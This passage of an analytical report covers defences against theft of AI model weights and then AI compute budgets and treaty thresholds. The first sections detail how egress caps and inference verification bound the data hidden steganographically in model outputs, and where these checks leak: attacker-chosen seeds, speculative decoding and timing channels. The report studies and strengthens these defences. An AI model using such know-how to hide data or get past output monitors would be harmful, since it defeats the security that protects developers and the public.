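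Monitoring content is much harder than counting bytes, because the monitor has to detect steganography, the hiding of data in ordinary-looking text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) cites a 2002 theorem that, if standard cryptography works, then for any practical detector there is in theory some way of hiding messages that it flags hardly more often than honest ones. A byte counter avoids this problem, but it doesn't distinguish answers from stolen weights under the cap.

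### What Anthropic has deployed

Anthropic has said publicly that it limits egress. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections defined in its safety policy. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) lists "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 new security controls. Many of the others follow established practice elsewhere, but the company calls the egress controls more unique and experimental.

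Anthropic's security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is stealing model weights. The company wrote that "over time" it expected rate limits low enough to make it very difficult to take the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems. Work on the limits had already improved detection and response, because staff first had to find out what data was leaving and why. The company added that it may eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, and that the controls are a step in that direction.

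Neither document gives a figure for the cap, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. ASL-3 is meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and insiders with no access to the systems that process weights. It doesn't cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or insiders with access to those systems.

Cloud partners may not have an egress cap. Anthropic requires partners who run its models to have equivalent controls and names nine, including audit logging and access approval. An egress limit isn't among them, though the list may not be complete. If a partner's site has no cap, the cap at Anthropic's own sites doesn't protect the partner's copy of the model. An outside critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate spies must cover spies at Google,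 Microsoft and Amazon. Limits on network traffic do little to stop someone who controls the building where the model is held.

In 2026 Anthropic began covering the security of model weights in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Two points from the August edition, which is 186 pages long according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026), are relevant to what an egress cap can add.

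Automated after-the-fact checks of how staff use the models still don't cover every employee or all use on sensitive clusters, according to a security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A byte counter on the only way out covers everyone behind it, including people who aren't individually monitored.

The other is an incident that a cap would have missed. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The company closed the access within 90 minutes of finding out. Nobody took any weights, and the contractors' traffic consisted of ordinary model answers.

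### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out a much stricter design. It describes what a laboratory would need to withstand the most capable state attackers, with operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The document is a non-binding version 0.1 from a non-profit task force that wants laboratories to have the option of this level of security by 2028 or 2029.

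The design air-gaps the laboratory's whole protected network and caps egress from the weight enclaves inside it to the rest of that network. The protected network can still link several buildings through encrypted lines. Each enclave contains the weights and the machines that need direct access to them, for example to train or run the model. Only tested and signed software may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there. A thief who got the weights past the egress cap would still have to cross the air gap.

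Hardware enforces the cap, which should therefore hold even when nobody detects an attempt to exceed it. The draft adds bandwidth accounting, a record of how much data has left. Only this record would show a rise in traffic that stays below the cap, such as from 30 to 60 GB a day under a 68 GB cap. Laboratories must also test regularly whether data can get out. Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to derive its own cap from the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

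A laboratory can save bandwidth by putting systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave, or by sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment and letting weaker models outside write the code. Rinberg and colleagues sketch a similar approach in their compression paper, with tighter caps for more capable models and only the question-and-answer method for the most capable one.

Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Each enclave sits in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. At 68 GB a day, moving a 2 TB model would take 29 days, so someone will carry a drive instead. A single drive can hold more than a month's allowance, and the network counter does not record it. The safety of that route depends on encryption, physical safeguards, and a rule that two authorised people must approve operations on the weights.

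The rule makes it hard for developers to train one model across several sites. A gradient has one number for each weight, so it can be as large as the model, and a cap low enough to stop the weights from leaving also stops the gradients. Ordinary distributed training exchanges gradients far more often than a courier could carry them. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under the rule. They offer one speculative workaround, reinforcement learning in which a courier carries gradients between sites once a day. They also leave open whether any long-distance connection can be secure against a state, even with several encryption devices in series.

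The scheme assumes that the model is "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and the draft calls for other controls where that is false. Whether it is true depends on the period over which outputs are counted, which the draft leaves to the organisation. A laboratory of 1,000 people sending out 36 GB a day, as in the earlier estimate, sends out the equivalent of a 2 TB model in 56 days, and 13 TB in a year. If a thief compresses the weights 16-fold, the laboratory's output equals their compressed size in three and a half days. So even for internal use the assumption holds only over short periods, unless the laboratory shrinks its output or stops most of it from carrying stolen data.

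The draft thanks the chief information security officer (CISO) of OpenAI, a former CISO of Google DeepMind and a deputy CISO of Anthropic for their contributions. Their contributions show interest across the industry, but they aren't evidence that any of these companies has built a weight enclave.

### Recomputing the answers

A busy public service can't lower its cap far enough to protect the weights, and output text is the one channel it can't easily restrict, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues note in a summary of their work. It can still try to reduce the share of that text an attacker could use to smuggle out weights. Inference verification does this by checking whether the model would have written an answer, either just before or just after the answer is sent.

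The check works because a language model's apparent randomness is mostly reproducible. A random-number generator picks each token according to the model's probabilities. It starts from a number called the seed, and anyone who has the same model, prompt and seed should get the same answer. Small differences remain because chips add numbers in varying orders and round the results differently, which occasionally changes which token is picked. The amount of information a thief can hide in the text is limited by how much the text can vary, so fixing the seed leaves only these small differences to exploit.

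In the system that Rinberg and colleagues propose, the customer-facing server logs every prompt, answer and random seed. A separate verification server recomputes a random selection of the answers, and the security team investigates large discrepancies. Hardware typically processes tokens three to ten times faster when recomputing an answer than when generating it, because the verification server already has the whole answer and can process every position at once.

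For each token, the verifier estimates the probability that an honest run with that seed would have produced it, given normal rounding noise. It also checks how the token ranks among the model's candidates by probability. It uses both results to assign the token to one of three classes.

| Class | Test | Most information the token could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Likely enough with the recorded seed | log₂ of the number of tokens that would also pass |
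| Suspicious | Fails that test, but is among the model's top 8 choices | 3 bits |
| Dangerous | Fails that test and ranks lower | About 16 bits |

If only one token would pass at some position, a safe token there carries no information, since log₂ 1 is zero. If two would pass, it carries at most one bit.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models with up to 30 billion parameters (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B). They took 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each. They calculated the most that any thief could get past the verifier, rather than simulating a theft, and they expect real thefts to achieve less.

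On the 30-billion-parameter model, the usable share came out below 0.5 percent of the roughly 16 bits an unchecked token can carry, or less than 0.08 bits a token. A service sending 1 TB of text a day sends about 5 × 10^11 tokens, which at 0.08 bits each could carry 5 GB a day. A thief would need 200 days instead of one to take a 1 TB model. (The paper gives the traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the one-day figure is right only for gigabytes.) The calculation leaves out compression of the weights, and the 16-fold compression assumed earlier would cut the 200 days to 12.5.

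The bound also depends on someone counting the suspicious tokens. The headline results use settings that flag fewer than 0.5 percent of honest tokens as suspicious, so at the normal rate these tokens add little. If the operator let any number of them through, they could carry 3 bits each, and the usable share could reach about 19 percent.

A tighter bound is possible if the thief's partner outside doesn't know the seed. In the experiments, rounding left a choice of tokens at only about 2 percent of positions, usually between two. That suggests roughly 0.02 bits a token, or an eighth of one percent. Rinberg and colleagues warn that this estimate is simplified, because a thief might find prompts that produce more such positions.

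### False alarms

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the verifier wrongly calls dangerous, of 10^-2, or 1 percent. Its list of contributions gives 10^-2 percent, or 0.01 percent. The results favour the lower figure. The plots show the rate in percent, and Rinberg and colleagues explain that they added the ranking test because the likelihood score alone rated about 0.1 percent of honest tokens as maximally suspicious, which would hardly have mattered if they had been aiming for 1 percent.

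At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per token, a 500-token answer would contain five false alarms on average, and nearly every answer would have at least one. At 0.01 percent, about one answer in twenty would. An operator who checks answers before they leave could regenerate the flagged ones, with some extra computation and delay. The operator could not investigate each alarm, because even at the lower rate, checking all 5 × 10^11 tokens a day would raise 50 million false alarms.

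The operator therefore has to pool the scores, for example by customer or machine, and look for a rate above normal. The best way to pool them depends on how a thief spreads out the theft. Nobody knows that in advance, so the paper leaves the choice to the security team.

The operator may not need to check every message. If 1 percent of messages carry stolen data, about 460 randomly chosen messages give a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and 12,460 give the same chance of including at least 100. At 2 kilobytes a message, 1 TB of daily traffic is 500 million messages, so the larger sample is only 0.0025 percent of them. If a thief tampers with fewer messages, the operator has to check more. Spot checks also find a theft only after some of the data has left, which in this example could be up to 10 GB a day.

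### What verification takes on trust

The method moves much of the burden from the inference servers, which the thief may fully control, to a smaller system that has to stay honest. The main assumptions are these:

- The verification server runs the right code, and the thief hasn't taken it over too.
- The log contains every answer exactly as it left, and nobody can alter it later.
- The thief can't predict or influence which answers the server will check.
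- The thief can't choose or bias the random numbers used to write an answer.
- Every outgoing message answers a real request, and no other route carries information out.

The verification server doesn't have to be fast, so a different team can run it on separate machines with simple code that rarely changes. It needs to send out little beyond its verdicts, so its egress cap can be very tight. Byte counters can help test the log. If the log accounts for 1 TB of answers but the link carried 1.1 TB, 100 GB left without a record.

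In the main text, Rinberg and colleagues allow an outside attacker to choose the random seed, but in an appendix they assume that no attacker can, and they warn that the guarantees weaken sharply if one does. They also recommend that companies prevent users from setting seeds. An operator who wants the stated protection should follow the appendix.

The experiments also had less random variation than a commercial service. When the team sent one prompt to OpenAI's hosted 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers forked at about 5 percent of the points in the resulting tree of texts. Llama 3.1 8B on the team's own machines forked at 0.2 percent. More variation makes more tokens look honest, so a thief can hide more data in them. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse. The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a smaller model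 drafts text to speed up a larger one. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely draft token, which could raise the share of output a thief can use.

Verification doesn't stop data from leaving through staff computers, stolen hardware or signals outside the text, such as the timing of replies. It also doesn't stop a competitor from training a model on the answers, because those answers are genuine model outputs. Rinberg and colleagues say verification isn't enough on its own and recommend an egress cap alongside it.

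### Whether the savings multiply

No source establishes that the gains from compression and verification multiply, and the verification paper doesn't test compressed traffic. If tenfold compression stretches a theft from one day to ten, and verification stretches it from one day to 200, using both won't necessarily stretch it to 2,000 days. For compression that returns the text word for word, the earlier arithmetic on the usable share suggests the gains don't multiply, and the thief still gets 5 GB a day.

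Rewriting answers more briefly is different, because it reduces the number of tokens. The next table uses a 1 TB model with uncompressed weights and 1 TB of original text a day. In each case the operator lowers the cap to match the remaining traffic.

| How the service sends its text | Days to steal if verification works | Days to steal if it fails completely |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | 200 | 1 |
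| Compressed tenfold, word for word | 200 | 10 |
| Rewritten four times shorter, then compressed | 800, if the limit per token stays the same | 20 |

Compressing the weights 16-fold cuts the 800 days to 50 and the 20 days to 30 hours. The 800-day figure is a conjecture. The verifier would also have to check the rewriting step, and terse text may leave more room for variation in each token than ordinary prose does.

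## Setting an allowance for high-risk compute

An egress cap can be based on the size of a model's weights, because a thief needs most of them for the copy to be useful. A compute budget has no similar starting point, because nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to make a model dangerous. Anyone who proposes one therefore has to choose both what to count and where to set the limit.

### Four kinds of limit

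The most familiar limit is the per-run threshold, the amount of compute, measured in FLOP, above which a single training run brings extra duties for the developer or is prohibited. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), developers of general-purpose models above this threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

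A rate cap limits the speed, in FLOP/s, of a cluster (a group of chips wired together to work as one machine). A period total limits how many FLOP one company or country may use in a month or a year, however many runs and machines it spreads them over. This total corresponds directly to the allowance A = (1 − m)L / n, which a ban or pause sets to zero.

Suppose a company has two clusters, each sustaining 10^20 FLOP/s. Together they perform about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A per-run threshold of 10^27 FLOP would let the company carry out six runs just below the threshold, and a rate cap of 10^20 FLOP/s per cluster wouldn't restrict the company. A yearly limit of 10^27 FLOP across both clusters would stop them after 58 days.

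A zero allowance for high-risk compute rarely bans all computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt only training runs above a threshold. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* gives a similar example, in which the US government asks companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover companies that are based in the US, do business there or use chips made there. The government would also say that it might lift the pause if other countries refused to take similar steps.

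A short pause may reduce the total by less than its length suggests. A company that stops training for a month gives up a twelfth of its yearly compute only if its chips stand idle. If the chips serve customers during the pause and the company later trains on more chips than usual, it may do as much training over the year as it would have without the pause. A pause therefore counts as a budget only if its terms specify which use stops and whether the company may make up the lost compute later.

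### What to count as high-risk use

Most proposals start with large training runs. Heim and Koessler justify this by arguing that more training compute tends to lead to fewer errors, which tend to mean greater capability, which tends to mean more risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and they call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Its practical advantages are that a developer can estimate the FLOP before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model or its data.

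Further training of a capable model is harder to count sensibly. Developers first pre-train a model on a large body of text and then post-train it, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples or rewarding good answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Yet fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. The highest share they knew of was about 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model. These figures suggest that if a model was pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP, another 10^23 FLOP of further training could improve it as much as 4 × 10^25 FLOP or more of additional pre-training. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sources, but a budget that counts every FLOP equally could greatly underestimate the effect of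 further training.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a separate limit for post-training. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The lower limit also covers any further training of models that existed before the treaty. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public, but a government can try to limit how much people improve it.

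In automated AI research, models write the code and run the experiments. The most dangerous result may be a better training method, which would let everyone reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research by law instead of giving it a FLOP allowance. They would check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers, and would limit training runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list. A FLOP budget for automated research would require information about the purpose of the work as well as how much compute it uses, in order to distinguish a model that is improving AI from the same model fixing a shop's website.

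The remaining candidate is running a dangerous model at scale, which can take as much compute as a large training run. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that a model with half a trillion parameters needs about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to handle a typical query. At the paper's figure of 2.5 billion queries a day for OpenAI, that comes to 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, nearly three quarters of the highest limit on a single training run in the next table. Almost all of this compute goes to harmless requests, so a budget that treated all inference as high-risk would mostly restrict ordinary uses such as recipes and homework help.

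Scher and colleagues leave inference largely unrestricted because controls on it would be more invasive. They want a halt to come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. They say that if such a model already exists, governments have to control inference too.

### Thresholds in the treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which give compute thresholds. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computation.) One of the four is *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and others. A fifth set of figures comes from an earlier draft treaty by Miotti and Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which differs greatly from *A Narrow Path*. A sixth comes from Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation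 (TAISC), as reported in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals.

| Proposal | No training above (FLOP) | Oversight above (FLOP) | No cluster faster than (FLOP/s) | Oversight of clusters faster than (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | 10^21 | – | – |
| Bilge (TAISC) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^23 | – | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – | – |
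| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 | – | 16 H100 chips, about 1.6 × 10^16 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

"Oversight" means different things in different rows. Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would require a licence, while Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above his lower figure. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer must hand over its code, its data and a FLOP estimate before starting, and on-site inspectors from both the US and China must then approve the run in writing. Koopmanschap and Barten list Al Ramiah and colleagues' 10^25 figure as a prohibition, but the original paper mentions it as an example of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny when crossed.

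The bans' thresholds, 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, differ by a factor of a thousand. Heim and Koessler put the cost of renting enough chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million in 2024. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 10^24 would have cost $0.7 million and one of 10^27 about $700 million. A ban at 10^27 would stop the biggest companies from going much further than they already have, since Bornstein and Bedi describe the largest runs as rapidly approaching that figure in January 2026. A ban at 10^24 would forbid anyone to repeat work that many developers have already done. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025, including V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, at about 3 × 10^24.

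Scher and colleagues chose the lower number by looking for a level at which models seem safe with today's methods, then went somewhat below the frontier of August 2025 to leave a buffer. They didn't calculate it as one would a limit on radiation doses. They say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they describe many of their figures as best guesses. In the budget formula, they chose L and its margin together by looking at models that had not yet caused a catastrophe. This is reasonable without a dose-response relation, but it gives no estimate of how much harm the limit prevents.

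Miotti and Wasil and Scher and colleagues both set a ban at 10^24 operations, but they count operations differently. Miotti and Wasil count 32-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored with 32 binary digits. Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit operations or count operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever gives the higher number. If one 32-bit operation converts to two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations counts as 1.2 × 10^24 under Scher and colleagues' method, which puts it above their threshold but below Miotti and Wasil's.

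The drafters expect their numbers to change, because efficiency gains let developers do more under any fixed cap. Members of Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the US and China both agreed to keep it.

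### How a rate cap becomes a budget

A cluster running at R FLOP/s for t seconds performs R × t FLOP, so a cap on its speed also limits how much computation it can do in a given period. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. At 10^19 FLOP/s, it takes about 3.2 years.

Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* propose the same ban on training, but their rate caps have very different effects. At Aguirre's cap, one cluster could complete three runs of the maximum size in a year. At the cap in *A Narrow Path*, it could perform only 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so the speed limit would constrain most developers well before the ban did. Aguirre's example applies the 10^20 FLOP/s cap to running a model, while Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a cap on processing speed in general. These figures assume that the chips sustain the full permitted speed. If the cap refers to rated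 speed and the chips run at half of it, each run would take twice as long.

A rate cap on each cluster doesn't limit the total compute of a company that owns many clusters. The chat service in Bornstein and Bedi's estimate uses an average of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, more than twice the cap in *A Narrow Path*, but a company could legally run it on three separate clusters. To limit the whole company's compute, the regulator would also have to limit the number of clusters or cap their combined speed.

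A rate cap can leave some compute unsupervised. Scher and colleagues, for example, would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. Assuming they run 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, they sustain about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

| Training total (FLOP) | Rule in the draft agreement | Time needed on 16 H100s |
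|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Inspectors must approve anything above this | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 | Ban on post-training above this | 73 days |
| 10^24 | Ban on all training above this | 2 years |

The cluster can do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, which is half the threshold above which training is banned and fifty times the threshold for monitoring. Each owner of such a cluster effectively has an unwritten annual allowance of that size.

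Scher and colleagues give the first and last times in the table and conclude that reaching the prohibited level on undeclared chips would be "somewhat impractical". That seems fair for a model trained from scratch, but the middle row, which follows from their assumptions, is less reassuring. Somebody who downloads a powerful public model could exceed the post-training limit in 73 days on hardware that no inspector visits. Scher and colleagues mention that the limit on undeclared chips might have to come down to 8, which would double the time to 146 days. At this scale, the post-training limit depends mostly on people obeying the law, since the hardware limit doesn't prevent them from exceeding it.

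### Why a per-run threshold leaves the total open

If each of N training runs stays below a threshold T, their total compute stays below N × T, but the threshold doesn't limit N. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that thresholds like those in EU and US rules would cover 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. The lowest threshold it discusses is 10^25 FLOP, so even 103 such models would have used more than 10^27 FLOP in total.

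Whether that matters depends on where the harm comes from. If only the most capable model is dangerous, a hundred weaker ones may not be as dangerous together, and the per-run threshold limits the right quantity. Heim and Koessler use this point to argue that the threshold is hard to avoid, because with a given training method, a developer who cuts a run's compute to stay below it ends up with a weaker model. But if harm comes from many people running many capable models, the harm grows with N.

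The argument also weakens when runs build on one another. Developers could exploit this to stay below a threshold, so a regulator has to decide what counts as part of the same run.

Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage in the preamble, a model's cumulative training compute covers everything the developer does to make the model more capable before releasing it. Fine-tuning counts as well as pre-training, and so does having a model write synthetic training text. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 for generating data and 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold of 10^25. Counting only pre-training would put the model 20 percent below the threshold.

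Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pre-training compute. They argued that the scaling laws connecting compute to performance describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds too little compute to change the total much. Counting fine-tuning would also be burdensome, because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and each version would need a new calculation and perhaps new tests.

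A budget for a set period should count each operation once, in the period when it took place. Suppose the developer in the example makes ten products from its pre-trained model and the generated data, using 1 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune each one. A regulator who wants to know how capable each product might be should count all the compute in its history, which is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP per product. Adding those ten figures gives 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, which counts the shared work ten times. The developer has performed only 1.95 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator that limits both compute per model and compute per period therefore needs a separate set of accounts for each.

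Counting compute by the date it was used leaves out earlier training. A company that trained a large model before the budget began can improve it afterwards with little compute, and the current year's total includes only the improvement. Scher and colleagues' separate limit for post-training partly addresses this, but a company with a strong old model is still far ahead of one that has to start from nothing.

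### From first filter to ban

Heim and Koessler argued for using compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models then help to decide which safeguards the developer needs. In their view, compute alone should generally not determine the safeguards.

The treaty proposals use the same measurement to ban models. A ban that catches a harmless model deprives everyone of it, while a filter only costs the developer some time on paperwork and testing. Scher and colleagues accept that loss because they think allowing a dangerous model could kill everyone, and they say they would rather limit capabilities directly if anyone could predict them before training. Their draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

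The evidence for the filter has also changed. Heim and Koessler wrote before OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which do better on hard questions by computing for longer before they answer. Scher and colleagues treat these models as an early sign that progress may depend less on huge training runs. If so, a count of pre-training compute alone will miss more of what makes a model capable. One of Heim and Koessler's two main examples, the US executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, was no longer in force by September 2025, when Al Ramiah and colleagues called it "the former US Executive Order".

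### Allowances that renew

A few writers have proposed limiting how much compute an actor may use in each period, which is closer to the worker's annual dose limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues include "compute usage quotas" among the rules a government could set. Aguirre suggests licences that permit a fixed amount of training or inference, measured in hours, FLOP or tokens, after which the user needs new permission. If the amounts are small, the regulator can turn a model off by not renewing its licence.

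*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026), an opinion article for the World Economic Forum, proposes a permit market for compute. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes and cap their total compute in each period. Developers would need permits for every unit they used on these runs, and could buy and sell the permits. The number of permits would depend on a risk multiplier, set with the help of independent tests of each developer's safeguards. The article gives no figure for the cap.

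Let wᵢ be developer i's multiplier and uᵢ its compute. The cap is then

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_ku_k ≤ (1 − m)L

A developer holding permits for 10^26 units could use 2 × 10^26 FLOP if its multiplier were 0.5, but only 5 × 10^25 if it were 2. The NRC's sum of fractions likewise converts different exposures to a common scale before adding them. However, the NRC can derive its conversion from how the body takes up each substance, whereas Christoph's multipliers would come from judgements about safeguards. If every developer obtained a multiplier of 0.5, the industry could use twice as many FLOP as the cap suggests, and the harm would stay within bounds only if the safeguards halved the risk per FLOP. Christoph warns that "compute is not harm" and would use permits alongside other rules.

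Bornstein and Bedi's yearly allowances are also tradable, but they apply to running models and are meant to save energy and help smaller companies. Bornstein and Bedi describe two common ways to hand out free allowances in carbon markets. Under grandfathering, a company's allowance A is a fraction γ of its past use H, so A = γH. Under benchmarking, the regulator decides how much pollution is reasonable per unit of output, such as a ton of steel, and each company receives allowances to cover that amount for every unit it produces.

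Benchmarking alone doesn't cap the total. If a company may use 10^15 FLOP per query and its queries double, its allowance doubles too. Benchmarking encourages efficiency, as Bornstein and Bedi want, but it breaks the condition that the allowances add up to no more than the limit. A risk regulator using benchmarks would have to scale down all the allowances whenever their sum passed the limit.

Another proposal, the Plan A scenario by Larsen and colleagues, has countries cap their total production of computers and robots and auction the right to build them, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). If such a cap applied to each year's production, the compute in use would still grow because older chips keep working, so a cap on use has to cover the whole stock of chips. With steady production and no chips wearing out, cumulative use rises with the square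 of time, so total use over ten years is 100 times the first year's.

### Dividing the total

Someone has to decide how to divide the total allowance. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 10^27 FLOP a year with a 10 percent margin, which leaves 9 × 10^26 FLOP to allocate. Three companies together used 15 × 10^26 FLOP last year, and a fourth wants to enter.

| Company | Used last year (10^26 FLOP) | Share by past use (10^26 FLOP) | Equal share (10^26 FLOP) |
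|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5.4 | 2.25 |
| B | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.25 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| Newcomer | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Total | 15 | 9 | 9 |

Grandfathering, with γ at 0.6, keeps the companies in their present order and gives the newcomer nothing. If companies expect it, they have a reason to use as much as possible before the regulator chooses the baseline year. Equal shares look fairer to small companies but cut company A by three quarters, and they depend on how the regulator counts companies. If company C split into two, there would be five shares of 1.8, and its halves would get 3.6 in total instead of 2.25. An auction avoids both problems but favours the companies with the most money.

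Trading makes the initial division matter less for who ends up using the compute, though the division still determines who gets paid. Company C could sell most of its equal share to Company A. Bornstein and Bedi hope efficient small companies and academics would earn money this way in a field that a few rich firms dominate.

Permit trading suits a safety budget less well than a carbon market because it can concentrate compute in a single training run. A ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, so only the total matters. But 9 × 10^26 FLOP in one training run may be far more dangerous than the same amount spread over fifty runs. Under equal shares without trading, no company in the example could do a run larger than 2.25 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. With trading, company A could buy all the permits and put the entire national allowance into one model. A tradable allowance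 therefore needs a per-run threshold as well. The regulator also has to decide whether companies may save permits from one year to the next, since that would let them do larger runs too.

The question of who divides the allowance is more contentious between countries than within one. Scher and colleagues would give control of their thresholds to a council that initially consists of the US and China, each with a veto. They argue that these two countries have the most power over AI and that a small council can act quickly. Other countries would have to follow limits they had no vote on, although the council could expand. Miotti and Wasil's annual conference would include every member state, which is fairer but probably slower.

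A country that sets an allowance on its own may mostly help its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the US alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the US and China without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. Carbon markets have a milder version of this problem because companies can move to places with looser rules, so many markets give allowances away for free.

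The money from an auction could ease some objections. Christoph would spend it on testing and auditing in countries that lack them. Plan A would pay it out to citizens as a dividend. But *Redistributive Policies* points out that a dividend shares only the proceeds, while a small group still owns the machines.

Any cap strict enough to limit compute use will also reduce growth. Scher and colleagues concede that their cap would mean forgoing useful AI and would hurt industry and financial markets. Bornstein and Bedi are more hopeful, and cite DeepSeek, which built competitive models cheaply while US export controls restricted its access to the best chips. That result is a success if the cap is meant to save electricity, but it counts against a cap meant for safety, because the company under the tightest limit learned to get more capability from each FLOP.

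Regulators of Europe's carbon market at first issued too many permits, and the price collapsed. They later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by about 47 percent, Christoph reports. A regulator capping AI compute would instead face pressure from companies to raise the cap. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If total use grew at that rate, a cap set at twice current use would begin to bind after six months.

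## Metering compute and attributing it to a use

A regulator who sets a compute budget has to find out how much computation took place and what it was for. The amount is easier to determine, because a chip's top speed limits how much it can do in a given time, whatever program it runs. Counting the chips is therefore enough to give an upper bound on the amount.

### Counting chips

A chip registry would list every AI chip with its owner and location. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global one, with a chain of custody for each chip from factory to user. The research group Epoch AI has already attempted a rough census from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Locations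 are harder to establish than owners. Epoch's survey, which covered only large data centres, found buildings that hold 15 percent of the chips.

New chips are easier to register than old ones because few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the fast memory the chips use. A regulator could count chips as they leave the factory, but an owner or smuggler could later move them without reporting it.

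*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to check where AI chips are. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras, which could start immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, servers around the world could send a chip coded messages, and the delay in its replies would show roughly how far it is from each server. The second method needs tamper-resistant chips, since anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

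A registry that counts chips exactly can still overstate the computation they perform, because many chips are idle for part of the day. A budget based on that count would err on the side of caution.

### Billing records and power meters

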